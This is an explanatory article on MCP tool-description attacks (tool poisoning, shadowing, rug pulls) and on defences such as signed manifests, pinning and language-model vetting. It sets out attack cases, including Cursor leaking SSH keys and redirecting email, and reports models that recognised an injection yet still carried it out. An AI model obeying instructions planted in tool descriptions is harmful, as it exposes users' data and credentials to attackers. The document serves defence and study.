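# Defending AI agents against malicious tool descriptions: signed manifests, language-model vetting and fixed rules

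## How can a tool's description attack an AI agent?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks by calling tools, which are functions that do things like search a database, read a file or send an email. The model cannot see a tool's code, so it relies on a short description supplied by the tool's author to decide which tools to call and what inputs to give them. Anyone who can write or alter that description can therefore influence what the agent does, sometimes without the tool running.

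Many agents receive tool descriptions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 and that OpenAI and Google later adopted. Its main software kits are downloaded nearly half a billion times a month, according to the July release post from the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers. Defenders have proposed three main checks on these descriptions: publishers can sign them digitally, a second language model can review them, and fixed rules can filter them. How well each check works depends on how the attacks work, which in turn depends on how a description reaches the model.

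### From the server to the model

MCP has three parties. The host is the AI application, for example Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. The server is the program that offers the tools, and it may run on the user's own machine or somewhere on the internet. The client is a connector inside the host, one for each server. The official architecture overview from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project walks through an exchange with a weather tool, which goes roughly like this:

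1. The client sends the server a request named `tools/list`.
2. The server returns a list of its tools. Each entry includes a name, a description of what the tool does and when to use it, and an input schema, which lays out the inputs the tool accepts. These fields together are the tool's descriptor.
3. The host collects the descriptors from all connected servers into one registry and makes it available to the model, typically by placing the text in the model's context (the text from which the model works out its next step).
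4. The user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model picks the weather tool and writes the arguments, here a city and a unit of temperature.
5. The host intercepts this proposed call and routes it to the right server as a `tools/call` request. The server runs the tool, and the host adds the result to the conversation.

Before July 2026, this exchange took place inside a protocol session that opened with a handshake. The current specification drops the session and the handshake but keeps the order of the steps. Each request now carries its own version and client details, and a client can cache the tool list for as long as the server's freshness hint allows. "Session" is still a useful word for a user's ongoing conversation with an agent. Servers can change their tools during that conversation. A client that has subscribed to change notices will fetch the new list when notified, but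 the protocol doesn't guarantee delivery of the notices.

The trouble starts at step 3, because a language model receives its instructions and its reference material as one body of text, and nothing in MCP marks a description as information to consult rather than an order to follow. The programmer Simon Willison described the general weakness in April 2025, writing that models trust any source of convincing text. This leaves them open to "confused deputy" attacks, in which someone without the authority to do something gets a program that has that authority to do it for them.

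The software between server and model does little to help either. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) audited eleven frameworks, which are code libraries for building agents, and a bare connection to OpenAI's interface. It found that all of them pass descriptions into the model's context unchecked. The description field has no length limit and no restrictions on content. The Model Context Protocol specification requires clients to distrust a tool's annotations, which are optional hints about its behaviour, unless they come from a trusted server, but its page on tools has no matching rule for descriptions.

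A descriptor can therefore influence the model before any tool runs. It may contain a rule about an unrelated task, and when the user later asks for that task, the model plans its work with the rule already in its context. The specification recommends that a human should always be able to deny a tool call, but that safeguard comes at step 5, after the descriptor has shaped the call. The call shown to the user may well be to a tool they trust.

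Approval can still help, because a user who reads every argument could notice a wrong email address. The maintainers of MCP's software kit rely on this. When Shaikh and Montaruli reported that descriptors can change after approval, the maintainers replied that the host's review of tool calls is the protection. That review works only if the dialog shows the complete arguments and the user keeps reading them, even after many calls.

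### Tool poisoning, shadowing and rug pulls

The attacker needs little access. In the threat model that Shaikh and Montaruli use, the attacker has published an MCP server and the victim has installed it alongside legitimate ones. The attacker cannot change the user's messages, the host's own instructions to the model, the framework's code or the model itself. The attack must therefore come through the text that the server sends, and the literature describes three main ways to abuse that text.

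Tool poisoning means placing instructions to the model in a tool's own descriptor. *Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2025) gives a mild example: a weather tool whose descriptor also calls for information about the user, supposedly to improve accuracy. A model that complies discloses data the tool doesn't need to look up the weather. The attacker controls the descriptor from its first publication, so there may be no earlier, clean version to compare it with.

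In shadowing, the malicious descriptor changes how the agent uses a different, trusted tool. Jamshidi and colleagues describe a descriptor that focuses on user-related data and is loaded alongside harmless ones. The model then treats the harmless tools as if they needed sensitive information too. The attacker controls only the malicious tool, so inspecting the trusted tool's descriptor, code and publisher may reveal nothing wrong. Shadowing is possible because the host pools descriptors at step 3, and users routinely combine servers. A March post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog concludes that risk is a property of the whole session and cannot be assigned to any single server.

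In a rug pull, an attacker makes a tool's descriptor malicious after someone has approved it. In the example from Jamshidi and colleagues, a changed descriptor has a notification tool also log user data, supposedly for verification. The change might arrive through a new package version, a registry synchronisation or a different answer from a remote server. *MCPThreatHive* (2026), a paper on threat intelligence for MCP, compares this to a supply-chain attack, because the protocol does not pin descriptions to a version and a server that passed an audit may therefore behave quite differently afterwards.

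The three attacks overlap, since an update can deliver a shadowing instruction, but their differences matter for defence. Pinning stores a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the approved descriptor and raises an alarm when the descriptor changes. This exposes a rug pull, but not a descriptor that was already malicious when the user approved it. A publisher can also sign descriptors, but signing a poisoned descriptor doesn't remove the malicious instructions.

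### Neighbouring problems: bad code and bad output

A malicious descriptor is different from malicious tool code. An email tool can have an accurate descriptor and code that secretly copies each message to a third party. No check on the descriptor will find this, because nothing is wrong with the descriptor. Conversely, the code behind a poisoned descriptor may be harmless or may never run.

Malicious tool output is a separate kind of attack. For example, a legitimate search tool might return a web page in which an attacker has planted instructions for AI agents. The attacker controls neither the tool nor its descriptor, and the text reaches the model only after a call. Researchers usually call this indirect prompt injection, a broad term for instructions that reach a model through outside material. Tool poisoning falls into the same broad category.

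One experiment suggests that findings about output attacks often won't carry over to descriptors. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) put attack texts from InjecAgent, a test set of output attacks, into tool descriptions. Against the small model Qwen3-8b, these texts succeeded in 0.1% of cases with the model's step-by-step reasoning switched on and never with it off. Attacks written specifically for descriptors succeeded in 41.8% of cases with reasoning on and 14.0% with it off. The researchers hypothesize that a tool's output stands out because the model has just read it, whereas a description is one entry among many and the model ignores it unless something ties it to the user's request.

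### The disclosure of April 2025

Invariant Labs, a company that develops security software for agents, named tool poisoning in its *MCP Security Notification* of 1 April 2025. Its researchers Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer demonstrated the problem with two experiments on Cursor, a popular coding agent.

In one attack, Cursor was connected to a server with a tool for adding two numbers. The tool had an extra text input, and its descriptor contained hidden instructions to fill that input with the contents of private files. Cursor read the user's configuration file and SSH keys (credentials for logging in to other machines) and sent them to the server. It asked for confirmation before calling the tool, but the dialog showed a simplified tool name and, even when expanded, did not show the full input. The user could not see the stolen key and approved what looked like a simple addition.

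The other experiment was a case of shadowing. The researchers connected Cursor to a trusted server with a tool for sending email and to a malicious server whose tool also claimed to add numbers. The adding tool did not have to run for the attack to work, because its descriptor contained a false rule about how the email tool worked. Cursor then sent all emails to the attacker's address, even when the user had named another recipient, and showed the change only in the arguments of the call.

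Invariant Labs recommended that clients show users the full descriptions, pin the versions of servers and tools, and put stricter boundaries between servers. The company also recommended its own security products, so it had a commercial interest, but the demonstrations are still concrete enough to be credible. Two successes on one agent show that the attack can work, but not how often it does.

### How often the attacks work

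MCPTox was the first large attempt to measure these attacks. Wang and colleagues built it on 45 real MCP servers with 353 authentic tools. The current text of the paper gives a total of 1,348 malicious test cases, but the counts listed for its three attack templates add up to 1,497, so one of these figures must be wrong. Each case pairs an ordinary user request with a poisoned tool. Language models drafted the cases from examples, and the researchers checked by hand that a legitimate tool on the server could perform the harmful action.

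In each trial, they placed the poisoned tool in the model's instructions alongside the server's legitimate tools, submitted the user's request and recorded which call the model proposed. An attack counted as a success only if the model proposed using a legitimate tool for the harmful action. Proposing a call to the poisoned tool counted as a failure because it would be less stealthy. The poisoned tool therefore never runs in a successful attack. Under the definitions above, a large share of the cases are shadowing, although the paper calls them all tool poisoning.

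Attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average across 20 model settings. OpenAI's o1-mini was the most vulnerable, at 72.8%, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 with reasoning off was the least, at 5.1%. The most effective template kept the user's intended call but changed one of its arguments, such as the recipient of an email. It succeeded in 46.7% of trials, perhaps because a call to the expected tool looks less suspicious. Models almost never recognised and refused an attack. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in under 3% of cases. When attacks failed, it was usually because the model ignored the planted instruction.

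Wang and colleagues also found that more capable models were often easier to attack, which they attributed to better instruction-following. This implied that progress in models would make the problem worse. The 2026 evidence is more mixed, and for some model families it suggests that more capable models are harder to attack.

On 22–24 July 2026 Shaikh and Montaruli ran 45 attack scenarios against 18 models through each of their 12 configurations, which makes 9,720 combinations. Every agent had access to a folder with a planted secret, to a legitimate server with file and web tools, and to a malicious server. The researchers also ran a "canary", a web server that logged any attempt to send it data. Overall 22.9% of the scored combinations ended in a successful attack. The spread between models was enormous:

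| Model | Attack success rate, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models were far more resistant than its older ones, but Mistral's newer Large 3 fell for twice as many attacks as Large 2. Refusals have also changed, at least among the top models. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of 530 trials, citing the poisoned description. However, in four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the instruction as a prompt injection and still carried it out.

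The 36.5% and 22.9% figures measure different things, so the lower one isn't evidence of improvement. MCPTox counted calls that a model proposed, while Shaikh and Montaruli used a stricter test that required the agent to dispatch the call or the canary to receive a request. Their count was looser in another way, because about half of their successes were calls to tools on the malicious server itself, and MCPTox scores a call to the poisoned tool as a failure. Their strictest category, in which the secret verifiably reached the canary, covers only 12.1% of the successes. The two studies also used different models and scenarios.

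The very low rates may also understate the risk. The scenarios derive from published techniques, and Shaikh and Montaruli acknowledge that a model may do well partly because it was trained on similar attacks. They cite MCP-ITP, a 2026 system that automatically generates shadowing-style attacks and has a reported success rate of 84.2%. An attacker who adapts to a particular model would presumably succeed more often than a fixed list of attacks.

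*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) found a similar pattern in a smaller comparison of attacks on WebMCP, a related interface through which web pages offer tools to agents. It tested two older models and three newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Three of the attacks that relied on the wording of descriptions succeeded less often on the newer models, by 13 to 18 percentage points, but two attacks that exploited the way tools get registered still worked 94% and 100% of the time. A better model may be less likely to follow a suspicious description, but it cannot fix the registration process that delivers it.

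Most known attacks can now be avoided with the right model, but nearly half may succeed with another. Users often don't choose the model, and a provider can change it, so there is a good case for checks outside the model and for some way to tell whether those checks work.

### How to score a defence

Four measures recur in tests of these checks:

| Measure | Calculation | Trials it uses |
|---|---|---|
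| Unsafe invocation rate | trials in which the agent carried out an unsafe tool call ÷ all trials | attacks |
| Block rate | trials in which the defence stopped the unsafe tool call ÷ all trials | attacks |
| False-positive rate | harmless tools or calls that the defence blocked ÷ all harmless tools or calls | harmless |
| Latency overhead | time with the check − time for the same operation without it | either |

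Jamshidi and colleagues write the unsafe invocation rate as

$$P_{\text{succ}} = \frac{E_{\text{unsafe}}}{E_{\text{total}}}$$

where $E_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the number of unsafe outcomes and $E_{\text{total}}$ the number of trials. It needn't add up to 100% with the block rate, because in some trials the model ignores the attack and there is no unsafe call to stop. This also means that the benefit of a defence depends on the model behind it. Blocking 90% of attacks matters a lot for an agent that would otherwise fall for half of them. For one that falls for 0.4%, it changes very little.

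The delay a check adds depends on when it runs. A review of tool descriptors can run when the client loads the tool list, and its result can be reused until the list changes. A review of proposed calls delays every call, and an agent may make dozens in one task.

A block rate alone is of little use to a buyer because it is measured only on attack trials. A filter that rejects every tool has a block rate of 100%, but it leaves the agent unable to do any work. With less extreme filters, too, stricter settings tend to block more legitimate tools as well as more attacks. The false-positive rate measures the share of legitimate tools that a filter blocks.

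Even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false, because most tools are presumably harmless. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple rule-based scanner that rejected 44.4% of their attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 7.2% of 125 harmless descriptions. If those rates held for 1,000 tools, ten of them poisoned, the scanner would flag about four poisoned tools and about 71 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false. Users who see that many false alarms will probably start to click through all the warnings, including the four correct ones.

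## What does a cryptographic signature on a tool manifest guarantee?

Checking a digital signature rarely rejects a harmless tool descriptor, because the check involves no judgement about wording. The publisher computes the signature from the descriptor and a private key, which is a large secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text. A harmless descriptor fails the check only if its text has changed since signing, or if the publisher and client prepared the text differently. However, a malicious descriptor passes just as easily once its publisher signs it.

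### From descriptor to verified signature

Take a weather tool called `get_weather`, with a one-line description and two inputs, a location and a unit of temperature. Signing proposals for MCP would handle it roughly like this:

1. The publisher chooses which fields the signature will cover. An attacker can write freely in any field that it doesn't.
2. The publisher converts those fields to a canonical form, which is one agreed sequence of bytes for a given set of data.
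3. A hash function, usually SHA-256, reduces the bytes to a 256-bit hash. Changing a single character produces a completely different hash.
4. The publisher signs the hash with the private key and distributes the signature in a manifest.
5. The client gets the public key by a route that the attacker doesn't control.
6. When the server answers `tools/list`, the client rebuilds the canonical form and the hash from the descriptor it received. It checks the signature with the public key and confirms that the key belongs to a publisher the user trusts. Only then does the host place the descriptor in the model's context.

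Step 5 is easy to get wrong. If a client downloads the public key from the same server as the descriptor, the signature doesn't protect it, because an attacker who controls the server can supply a new key and a matching signature. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025), a signing proposal for MCP, suggests shipping the keys with the host application, keeping them in a trusted registry or relying on certificate authorities, organisations that vouch for who owns a key.

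The client also needs a rule for unsigned tools. If it accepts them, an attacker can get around the check by deleting the signature. Bernstein's *MCP server signing and supply-chain scan*, the documentation of a program that runs AI agents, describes a strict mode that refuses unsigned servers. Existing installations start in a mode that only logs a warning, so that an upgrade doesn't break them, and signatures don't protect them until someone changes that setting.

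### Why JSON needs a canonical form

MCP descriptors use JSON, a text format that can represent the same data in many ways. A server can list the location and unit in either order, and can add spaces or line breaks. Programs treat these versions as equal, but each has a different hash. Software often reads JSON and writes it out again in its own style, so a signature over the raw text could fail even though nobody had tampered with the descriptor.

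*RFC 8785*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines the usual remedy, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS). JCS removes whitespace between elements and sorts property names at every level, but keeps lists in their original order. It also writes each number in only one way, so 4.50 becomes 4.5 and 2e-3 becomes 0.002. The publisher and client both apply these rules before hashing, so the descriptor can be sent with any formatting. The older alternative is to encode the exact original bytes and sign those, but then the signed object is no longer readable JSON.

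Two of the rules matter for security. JCS forbids an object from having two properties with the same name. Without that rule, an attacker could send a descriptor with two descriptions, and the program that checks the signature might read one while the host gives the model the other. JCS also leaves Unicode characters unchanged. An accented letter can be encoded as one character or as a plain letter followed by a separate accent, and the two look identical on screen but produce different hashes. An attacker therefore can't add invisible characters after signing without invalidating the signature, but a program that normalizes text in transit will also break valid signatures.

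Rundgren and colleagues published JCS as an informational document, not an internet standard, and there are other schemes. The specification of The Update Framework, a system for securing software updates, uses one called "canonical JSON" in its examples. The publisher and client have to agree on a scheme, or harmless tools will fail the signature check.

A tool descriptor's input schema can contain references to definitions stored elsewhere. If the signature covered only the reference, an attacker could change the definition without invalidating the signature. *Tool Metadata Poisoning* therefore proposes a signing scheme, the Canonical Tool Manifest Specification (CTMS), that copies the definitions into the schema before computing the canonical form.

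### RSA, Ed25519 and the time a check takes

RSA and Ed25519 are two widely used signature schemes. An RSA public key consists of a number $n$, the product of two secret primes, and an exponent $e$. The private key is another exponent, $d$. If $h$ is the hash with some padding, the publisher computes the signature $s$ and the client reverses the operation:

$$s = h^{d} \bmod n, \qquad s^{e} \bmod n = h$$

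Anyone can do the second calculation, but the first requires $d$, and nobody knows a practical way to find $d$ without the two primes.

Ed25519 uses points on an elliptic curve, which one can add together and multiply by whole numbers. The publisher has a secret number $a$ and publishes the point $A = aB$, where $B$ is a fixed point that everyone knows. To sign a message $M$, the publisher derives another secret number $r$, computes $R = rB$ and $S = r + H(R, A, M)\,a$, where $H$ is a hash function, and sends $R$ and $S$. The client checks that

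$$S B = R + H(R, A, M)\, A$$

The equation holds because multiplying $S$ by $B$ gives $rB$ plus the hash times $aB$. Recovering $a$ from $A$ is infeasible with today's computers. Ed25519 does its own hashing, so it can take the canonical text directly, without step 3.

An Ed25519 public key takes up 32 bytes and a signature 64 bytes, while an RSA signature of comparable strength takes up 384 bytes. Ed25519 also signs much faster. RSA usually verifies faster because its public exponent $e$ is small, but both are quick enough for a client. In the paper that introduced Ed25519, *High-speed high-security signatures* (2011), Daniel J. Bernstein and colleagues measured 273,364 processor cycles per verification on an Intel Westmere chip. At 2.4 gigahertz that is about 0.11 milliseconds, so even this old processor could check 100 descriptors in roughly 11 milliseconds.

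That figure covers only the cryptographic arithmetic. If the client also has to download a manifest or check online whether a key is still valid, the network request will take far longer. Caching avoids most of that delay, but a cached result may not reflect a recent revocation.

### Unaltered, attributable and harmless

A valid signature can guarantee that a tool manifest's text hasn't changed since it was signed and that a known party issued it, but not that the text is harmless. People often confuse these three guarantees.

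A valid signature doesn't by itself show who signed a manifest, because anyone can generate a key and sign with it. The client needs separate evidence of whose key it is, and the user has to decide to trust that party. In the Bernstein software, a manifest with a valid signature still fails if its publisher isn't on the operator's list. The evidence of who owns a key can also be wrong. The certificate authority VeriSign once issued a certificate in Microsoft's name to someone who falsely claimed to work there (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010, *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*).

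The literature is most confusing on whether a signature guarantees that a tool is harmless. Bhatt and colleagues write that signatures thwart tool poisoning, but they define tool poisoning as impersonation. In their example, an attacker copies the name, description and schema of a trusted document scanner and claims to be the same provider. A signature stops this because the attacker doesn't have the provider's private key. It doesn't stop tool poisoning in Invariant Labs' sense, because an attacker can publish a poisoned tool under their own name and sign it with their own key.

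*Tool Metadata Poisoning* acknowledges this limit more openly, warning that a signed malicious description is more dangerous than an unsigned legitimate one, presumably because users and software are more likely to trust signed text. A host that displays a "verified" badge should therefore make clear that it has verified the publisher, not the content.

A signature on the descriptor also guarantees nothing about the tool's code. A manifest can include a hash of the program files, as Bernstein's does, so that a client can check a server it installs locally. The client can't check a remote server this way because it never receives the code.

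### Pinning and its blind spot

Pinning needs only the stored hash of the approved descriptor, with no keys. The publisher doesn't have to cooperate, so pinning works with every existing server, including the great majority that sign nothing.

Pinning a descriptor when it is approved, which engineers call "trust on first use", does not protect a client if the descriptor is already malicious. The client will raise an alarm only if the descriptor later changes, for example when somebody removes the malicious text. Update systems can have the same problem. According to a comment in the source code of Fuchsia, an operating system from Google, starting this way gives weaker guarantees than starting with keys known in advance.

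First use recurs on every new computer, after every lost settings file and whenever a server adds a tool. An attacker could leave all the approved tools untouched and add one whose descriptor shadows them. A client that compares only the hashes of known tools would miss this, so clients should also raise an alarm when a new tool appears. An organisation can reduce the risk at first use by having one careful reviewer approve each tool and distributing the resulting hashes to everyone else.

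Pinning doesn't distinguish a corrected typo from an attack either, so the user has to decide about every change. Signatures are more convenient because they let a publisher's updates through without a prompt, but they also let through an attack by a publisher who turns malicious.

### One descriptor, five cases

Suppose the malicious version of `get_weather` has an extra input that collects the user's recent messages. What each check achieves depends on who made the change and when:

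| What happens | Publisher's signature | Pin on the approved text |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters the descriptor in transit | Fails | Alarm, except on first use |
| An outsider changes it on the server after approval | Fails, unless the outsider can also sign | Alarm |
| The publisher changes it and signs the new text | Passes | Alarm |
| It is malicious from the first release | Passes | No alarm |
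| An attacker substitutes an older signed version | Passes, unless the client compares versions | Alarm, unless the client still accepts the old hash |

An encrypted connection to the right server already prevents most tampering in transit. But if an intruder changes the descriptor on the server itself, the client receives the malicious text over that secure connection. A signature is most useful in this case, provided the private key is kept off that server. If the publisher's build system signs every release automatically, an attacker who gets into the build system also gets a valid signature.

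When the publisher makes the change, only the pin reveals it, and the user still has to recognise the danger, which may be hard. *Tool Metadata Poisoning* gives the example of a document search tool whose original description mentions only searching by keyword. The revised description adds an instruction to include the full text of documents in the response, not just summaries. The change looks like an improvement, but it could expose confidential documents to anyone who can read the agent's logs.

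Neither check protects against a tool that was malicious from its first release. The signature at least ties the text to a key, and if the key is linked to a real identity, investigators know whom to ask. Being traceable in this way may deter an established company, but it won't deter someone who registers a throwaway account.

In a rollback attack, the attacker presents an old version of the manifest that the publisher did sign. For example, an early `get_weather` might have asked for the user's home address before the publisher removed that input. The old signature is still valid, so the client has to record the newest version it has received and reject anything older.

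### ETDI and CTMS

ETDI, short for Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, combines signatures with a memory of what the user approved. Bhatt and colleagues have the provider sign the name, description, schemas, version number and a list of the permissions that the tool needs. Any change requires a new version and a new signature. The client rejects a definition whose signature is invalid, and otherwise compares it with its records:

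- If the tool is new, or the version is newer than the approved one, the client asks the user for approval.
- If the version number is the same but the content differs, it logs tampering and asks again.
- If the version is older, it logs a warning, and a separate policy decides whether to allow it.

These rules catch a publisher who changes a descriptor and re-signs it, which a signature alone doesn't. The paper leaves the handling of rollbacks unresolved. As written, its pseudo-code logs the warning, records the older version as approved and reports success, so a developer who copied it without adding a policy would build a client that accepts rollbacks.

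The proposal also ties tool definitions to OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving programs limited access to a service through tokens. An identity provider issues a token for a particular tool, version and set of permissions, and the client accepts tokens only from providers it trusts. The identity provider can centrally revoke the credentials of a compromised tool. But everyone has to trust the identity provider, and an attacker who took control of it could issue valid tokens for any tool.

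ETDI overstates its protection against changes in a tool's code. Bhatt and colleagues describe a wallpaper tool whose provider quietly alters the server so that it searches the user's documents and uploads some of them. They propose that the signed definition include a hash of the tool's API contract, a formal list of the requests its backend accepts. But the altered program can upload files without any change to that contract, and the provider who altered the server also supplies the hash. OAuth permissions would help if the documents were in an online service that enforces them, but a program running locally with access to the user's files doesn't need OAuth permission to read them.

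Bhatt and colleagues also propose a policy engine that evaluates every call and can restrict which tools may call which others. This could limit the harm from shadowing but would add some delay to each call. They offer a prototype to show that ETDI is feasible, but report no measurements of how many attacks it blocks or how much time it adds.

CTMS is narrower and concentrates on the integrity of the descriptor. Version 1.0 appeared on 2 June 2026, according to the archive record of *CTMS* (2026). The signature covers the tool's name, title, description, input schema, output schema, annotations and execution constraints. Annotations are included because a client might relax its precautions for a tool marked as read-only. The publisher signs through Sigstore, a public signing service, to produce a "sealed tool manifest" containing the canonical text, its hash, the publisher's identity and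 the signature.

In a demonstration, the CTMS software blocked all four altered versions of a descriptor, including one that *Tool Metadata Poisoning* labels a rug pull. This result was certain, because any edit changes the hash. A rug pull is harder to catch when the publisher issues a new manifest for the malicious text, because the hashes then match. CTMS has a versioning scheme that separates breaking changes from others, which a client could use to decide when to ask the user again.

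CTMS also has an offline mode that compares hashes without verifying the signature. This is safe if the client has already verified its copy of the manifest, in which case the check amounts to pinning. If the client fetches both the manifest and the descriptor from a compromised server, the attacker can replace both and the hashes will still match.

### Stolen keys and old versions

All of this assumes that the private key stays private. In August 2008 an intruder broke into the server that the Linux distribution Fedora used to sign its software. A passphrase protected the key, but staff typed it on that same server. Fedora then sent users a new key in a package signed with the old one, which the intruder might have had. Around the same time, an attacker got malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other machines, signed with Red Hat's key. Red Hat believed that special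 hardware had kept the key safe, but the signatures were valid and the company had no secure way to revoke them.

Samuel and colleagues draw the lesson that an attacker who can get arbitrary files signed is as dangerous as one who has the key. Their answer was The Update Framework (TUF), which divides the authority to sign among separate roles:

| Role | What it signs | What a thief with only this role's keys can do |
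|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid keys for every role | Take over completely |
| Targets | The hashes of valid files | Nothing yet |
| Snapshot | The current version of each targets list | Nothing yet |
| Timestamp | A short-lived statement of which snapshot is the latest | Keep clients on old data until it expires |

An attacker without the root keys needs the targets, snapshot and timestamp keys together to deliver a malicious file. Each role can also require several signatures, say three out of five, so a thief with two of those keys can't sign for that role. Some projects automate the snapshot and timestamp roles and keep those keys online, so most of the protection comes from the targets keys.

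To rotate or revoke a key, the holders of the root keys likewise sign a new list that leaves out the old or stolen key. To prevent rollback, the client refuses any metadata older than what it has already seen. Expiry dates deal with the "freeze" attack, in which an attacker keeps sending the same outdated data so that the client never learns of an update. The Update Framework's *Security* page says that trust should expire unless someone renews it.

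For MCP, a registry could hold the root keys and delegate `get_weather` to its publisher, who could then sign descriptors only for that tool. Samuel and colleagues tried this arrangement on PyPI, the main collection of Python libraries, with a separate role for each of more than 8,000 libraries. The snapshot file grew to about 1.5 megabytes, or 460 kilobytes compressed, and changed with every new release. Python's installer already downloaded about that much on each run, so the extra download seems acceptable for a registry of similar size.

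Even some people who use TUF criticize it. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls the constantly renewed timestamps the most controversial part of the design, because they address a narrow threat. The objection has some force for descriptors, because reading last month's description of a weather tool is usually less harmful than missing a security patch for a web browser. Version checks are also easy to get wrong. Cybersecurity Help's *#VU65785* records a flaw in the Go implementation of TUF that let attackers force older software on clients.

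Sigstore addresses key theft by getting rid of long-lived keys. Red Hat (2021) introduced it as a way for developers to sign code without managing keys. The developer logs in with an existing account, such as a Google or GitHub account, and the software creates a new key pair. A certificate authority called Fulcio issues a short-lived certificate that binds the public key to the account. The developer signs once, and the software then discards the private key. Rekor, a public log that anyone can add to but nobody can delete from, records the signing.

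An attacker then has no key to steal but can target the publisher's account instead, because anyone who takes over that login can sign as the publisher. Account owners can discover this by watching the log for signatures they didn't make, although some clients may have accepted the malicious descriptor by then. The client also has to know which account to expect, because a valid Sigstore signature from the wrong account proves only that somebody logged in to that account.

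Sigstore alone doesn't prevent rollback. Its log records when each signature was made, so a signature stays valid after its certificate expires. Without this record, every tool would fail verification within the hour, but the record also keeps old descriptors valid. A client that uses Sigstore still needs to remember which versions it has seen, as a TUF client does.

### What a signature would have done about postmark-mcp

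In September 2025 the security company Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server found in use. The package, `postmark-mcp`, let AI agents send email through Postmark. A developer had copied Postmark's own code from a public repository and uploaded it under the same name to npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages. Koi counted 15 clean versions before version 1.0.16 added a single line that blind-copied every email to an address the developer controlled.

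Postmark confirmed the outline of the incident and said that it had nothing to do with the package and had not previously published its server on npm. When Koi contacted the developer, he gave no explanation and deleted the package, but this did not protect people who had already installed it.

The scale of the Postmark-MCP attack is uncertain. Koi, which sells protection against such packages, cited 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that about 300 organisations were sending the attacker 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Paubox, an email security company, put total downloads at 1,643. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. The 15 clean versions may therefore have had only two days to earn trust, although Koi wrote that a tool can do so for months before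 becoming malicious.

A signature on the descriptor would not have caught the change, because the developer controlled the package and could have signed version 1.0.16 as easily as earlier versions. According to Koi, only the one line of code changed, so the descriptor would also have matched its pin. A pin on the whole package would have flagged this update, but also every harmless one before it, and a user who had approved those would probably have approved this one. Staying on an older version would have worked, but only by luck, since nobody had reason to think that 1.0.15 was better.

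A signature could have exposed the impersonation at the start. If Postmark had signed its server, and clients had required Postmark's signature for any tool with that name, they would have rejected every version of the copy, including the clean ones. Both conditions are hard to meet, because Postmark had no npm package to sign, and a user who saw a valid signature from an unknown developer would have had to know to expect Postmark's instead.

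Impersonation has continued. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes an npm package from June 2026 that posed as the official MCP server for the database PostgreSQL. The package ran its malicious code during installation, before any client could request its list of tools. A signature check at `tools/list` comes too late for such a package, so the installer would have to check the publisher before running any code.

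## How well can a second language model spot a malicious description?

A client can't tell from a signature whether a description is harmful, so somebody still has to read the text. Users have difficulty doing this well. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analysis of Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), a study of seven MCP clients, notes that some approval dialogs contain every parameter but make the user scroll sideways to see the full values. In LLM vetting, a second language model reads the description instead. In tests, these models have caught anywhere from none to nearly all of the attacks, and several have also flagged a large share of harmless tools.

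### One review per descriptor or one per call

A reviewer can check a tool when it arrives or when the agent wants to use it. In the first case, called descriptor review, the client sends each descriptor to the reviewer after `tools/list` and before the host places it in the main model's context. The reviewer returns a risk score, and if the score exceeds a threshold, the client rejects the tool or asks a person. The client can store the verdict with the descriptor's hash and repeat the review only when the hash changes.

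A detector's accuracy can depend heavily on its threshold. MindGuard, which computes its score from the main model's internal attention patterns, caught 91.2% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 0.9% at one threshold, but a looser threshold raised the false-positive rate to 38.9%. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) gives these figures in a comparison of published defences.

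Some systems use two thresholds and refer everything in between to a person, which makes their results easy to misread. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş audited their own layered defence, CASCADE. With its language-model reviewer switched off, CASCADE had a false-positive rate of 11.7% if every referral counted as an alarm, and 1.5% if only outright blocks counted. The lower rate is misleading on its own, because the system blocked under 1% of attacks and sent 68.5% of all requests to a person.

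In call review, the second model gives a verdict each time the agent proposes to use a tool. Jamshidi and colleagues write it as

$$\mathbb{I}_{\text{safe}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{vet}}(\mathcal{P}', \tau^{*}, d^{*})$$

where $\mathcal{P}'$ is the prompt, $\tau^{*}$ the tool that the main model has chosen and $d^{*}$ that tool's descriptor. The result is 1 for safe or 0 for unsafe, and a 0 makes the client block the call and log it. Like human approval, this check comes only after the descriptors have influenced the main model.

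What a reviewer could notice depends on what the client gives it:

| Attack | One descriptor at a time | All descriptors together | Each call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly suspicious instructions in a tool's own descriptor | Visible | Visible | Visible if the agent calls that tool |
| Shadowing | Visible only if the text gives away its target | Visible | Often visible only in the arguments |
| Needless request for data | Looks like an ordinary input | Looks like an ordinary input | Visible when set against the user's request |
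| Accurate descriptor, malicious code | Not visible | Not visible | Not visible |

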